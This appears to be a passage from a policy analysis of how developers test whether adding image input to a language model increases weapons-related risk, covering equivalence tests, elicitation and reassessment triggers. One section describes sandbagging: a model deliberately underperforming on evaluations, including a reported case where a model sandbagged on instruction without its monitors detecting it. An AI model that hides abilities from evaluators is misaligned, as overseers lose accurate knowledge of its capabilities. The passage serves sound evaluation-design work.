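An equivalence test guards against finding equivalence just because there were too few questions, but not against a badly run experiment. If the images load at low resolution, or the model refuses more often when given an image, the new model's score falls toward the old one's and the developer may find equivalence by mistake. Such errors favour a developer who hopes to show equivalence, whereas in an ordinary test for improvement they would make the hoped-for result harder to get.

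Developers do make such errors. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The 2024 review of Anthropic's evaluations found that some did not use basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it probably had not underestimated its models substantially.

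Weak elicitation, or failing to draw out what a model can do, is a particular danger with a new kind of input. Testers have had years to learn to prompt text models, but may give the first vision model a single unedited image and a default prompt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. Its examples include tools, fine-tuning and giving the model more computing time to answer.

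OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may eventually get from a model. Its Preparedness Framework also calls for fine-tuning during the tests if the company plans to release the weights. An upper bound from an equivalence test therefore applies only to the set-up that the developer tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly reports, from the company's own experience, that getting the most scientific help from a model is difficult and error-prone even for expert researchers who know language models well.

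Developers can catch many of these failures with a positive control, a set of harmless images on which vision should clearly help. If the new model doesn't beat the old one on those either, the test is faulty or the model can barely interpret images. A lack of gain on the relevant images is more convincing when the same test also shows a gain on the control images.

A developer should drop a saturated capability test rather than use it to show that the old and new models are equivalent. If the old model already scores 96%, the new one can gain at most 4 points, so it can't exceed a 5-point margin even if its vision is much better. OpenAI has dropped two of its tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them. A test can also be so hard that both models guess, in which case a real improvement in perception may not change either score.

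The most difficult case is a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. This shows that the model can hide an ability when told to, but not that it did so in the chemical and biological tests. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 found no instances of sandbagging, but it may have missed some.

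A positive control wouldn't detect a model that deliberately misread dangerous pictures but read harmless ones well. OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging, or a conservative upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried. A developer using the conservative estimate often couldn't claim that vision adds nothing, because the estimate may exceed the margin.

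### Help that is already available

If people can already get the same help elsewhere, one more model that provides it may add little risk. The argument is strongest when that help comes from a model whose weights are public, because nobody can withdraw them. A template safety framework from METR (2025) applies this reasoning to security. It exempts a company from certain protections against weight theft if the company's model is less capable than at least one open-weight model on the market, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

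The comparison is much weaker if the other model is a product with safeguards. Claude Fable 5 may understand laboratory images well, but its classifiers blocked most of the requests in VIALS. A rival model without those classifiers would give a malicious user new help, even if it were no better at reading images.

Equal overall scores don't show that two models would help a beginner equally. A competitor's model may know more biology but read photographs less well, so the new model's vision could still give a beginner help they can't get now. The developer has to test both models on the relevant images. It should also test combinations, such as a text-only model with a separate image reader, which performed surprisingly well in one of the chemistry tests.

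OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their use of this argument. If OpenAI relaxes its requirements in response to a competitor's release, it must still keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. If Anthropic relies on the argument when risk across the industry is high, it must describe its competitors' capabilities and protections. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what others already offer.

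### Relying on an earlier assessment

Developers release models too often to repeat every study each time, so they need rules for deciding when an earlier assessment still applies. Anthropic's policy requires a new public risk analysis when the company releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model it has already publicly analysed. The policy doesn't define "significantly more capable" or tie it to a score.

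Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, so it ran only automated chemical and biological tests, without expert red-teaming or trials with people. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on some of the automated tests, including VCT in the original set-up.

Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger than Opus 5. It asked Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5 to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its one run. Opus 5 didn't complete the task in either of its two runs, and in one of them it abandoned part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs. Three runs are a small sample, but the results fit Anthropic's observation that Opus 5 tends to lose time on unnecessary checking.

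If one model falls short of a threshold, another model that is no better at the relevant tasks also falls short. Anthropic calls this "a bound inherited from a more capable prior model" in its system card for Mythos 5. The protein-design project tests sustained scientific work, so it is useful evidence about CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but much weaker evidence about whether a beginner with a photograph would get better advice.

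Anthropic's earlier models could already read images, so Opus 5 did not add vision. If it had, a risk bound inherited from a text-only model would have been hard to defend, because a small model that can see may be much better at finding a fault shown in a picture than a large text-only model that is more capable overall.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers an existing model if "significant new features" mean that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, and image input would probably qualify. But under a footnote, models fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. A company that adds vision through further training could try to invoke either provision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of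 its own leaders, decides unclear cases.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), contains separate rules for legal compliance. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. For models covered by European law, the company updates its risk report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined the basis for accepting the risk. The framework's examples are a material change in capability through further training, a riskier use or integration, and a serious incident.

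The European code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, but lets companies reuse any parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at trigger points they choose.

| Rules | What prompts new testing or analysis | Do they name a new input type? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (version 3.4) | A release "significantly more capable" than models already analysed | No |
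| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A frontier model, significant new features or unexpected gains in capability | No, though new features probably include it |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Material changes in capability, use or integration, or a serious incident | No |
| European code's examples for lighter tests | Time, computing, stage of development, user access or affordances | Not among the examples |

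"Affordances" are what a system allows a model to do, so a developer could count image input as one. Leaving this to interpretation is risky because a developer may judge "capability" from text tests, and those scores would not change after it added a vision adapter to a frozen model.

The European code also has lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, such a model can skip independent external evaluation, and whether it qualifies depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also mentions an exemption from publishing summaries. If the benchmarks contain no images, a text-only model and its vision-capable successor could look equally safe even though no one has tested the effect of adding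 vision.

### Small increases that add up

If a developer compares each model only with its predecessor, small gains can add up to a large one. With a margin of 5 points and a test big enough to measure precisely, ten successive models that each improve by 3 points would all pass, but the last would score 30 points higher than the original model.

This pattern is already starting to appear in published scores. In SecureBio's VCT results, OpenAI's scores rose about 2 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly 4 more with GPT-6 Astra. Each gain is below 5 points, but their total is above it. Vision may account for only part of the rise, and some of it may be due to chance.

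Anthropic's older policy had a safeguard against small gains adding up unnoticed across releases. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic compared each new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, however many releases had come in between. The policy required another full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines additional computing with better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques.

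Neither trigger was designed for vision. Adding an adapter may fall far short of a fourfold increase in effective compute, which Anthropic planned to track using subjects such as coding and science. The six-month limit would eventually have applied, but possibly long after release.

Under the current policy, Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. A system card can count as such an analysis, and Anthropic publishes one with each major release, so the reference point can rise every time. On its own, this rule would be open to the objection that small increases can add up.

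Anthropic doesn't rely only on comparing a new model with the last release. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report that covers all its public models and assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. Its CB-2 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold also refer to fixed baselines from earlier years. Under its governance framework, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the risk report for its most capable models, based on what has changed since the last update. It doesn't need to update the report if a more capable model is due within a month.

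The objection is therefore decisive against a policy that only compares each model with the previous one, but it is weaker against companies that also assess absolute risk. It still partly applies to them because an absolute judgement can be coarse. A model that a company already treats as CB-1 can improve over several releases and remain CB-1 without anyone calculating how much more it now helps a beginner.

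For vision, a developer could compare every later model with the last text-only model it assessed in full, and set a margin for the total difference between them. It would have to keep the old model and rerun it with current software, since software changes alone have moved VCT scores by several points. Years of progress in text would eventually push a new model past the margin even if its vision had barely improved. Passing the margin should therefore lead to a full assessment, which can separate the effects of text and vision, rather than to an automatic ban on release.

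### What should reopen the judgement

OpenAI's governance framework commits the company to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. A developer that concludes that vision is unlikely to matter could write such a list on the day it reaches the conclusion. The list should include at least these changes:

- The developer trains the language weights again, or replaces the text model underneath the adapter.
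- It installs a better image encoder, raises the image resolution, or trains on scientific images.
- The model gains tools for cropping and measuring pictures, more time to reason, or the ability to watch live video.
- Users gain the ability to fine-tune the model or download its weights.
- Someone finds a way of prompting the model that greatly improves its reading of images.
- The original test turns out to be faulty or saturated, or evidence emerges that the model underperformed on it.
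- The freely available model used as a comparison disappears from the market or gets stronger safeguards.
- The total gain since the last full assessment exceeds the margin.
- A laboratory trial finds that photographs help beginners more than the benchmarks suggested, or an actual incident points the same way.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can respond to any of these by switching off image input or tightening safeguards while it investigates. A company that plans to publish the weights should instead test the likely changes before release by giving the model tools and fine-tuning it on harmless laboratory images. It should conclude that added vision is unlikely to matter only if that still holds for the improved version.
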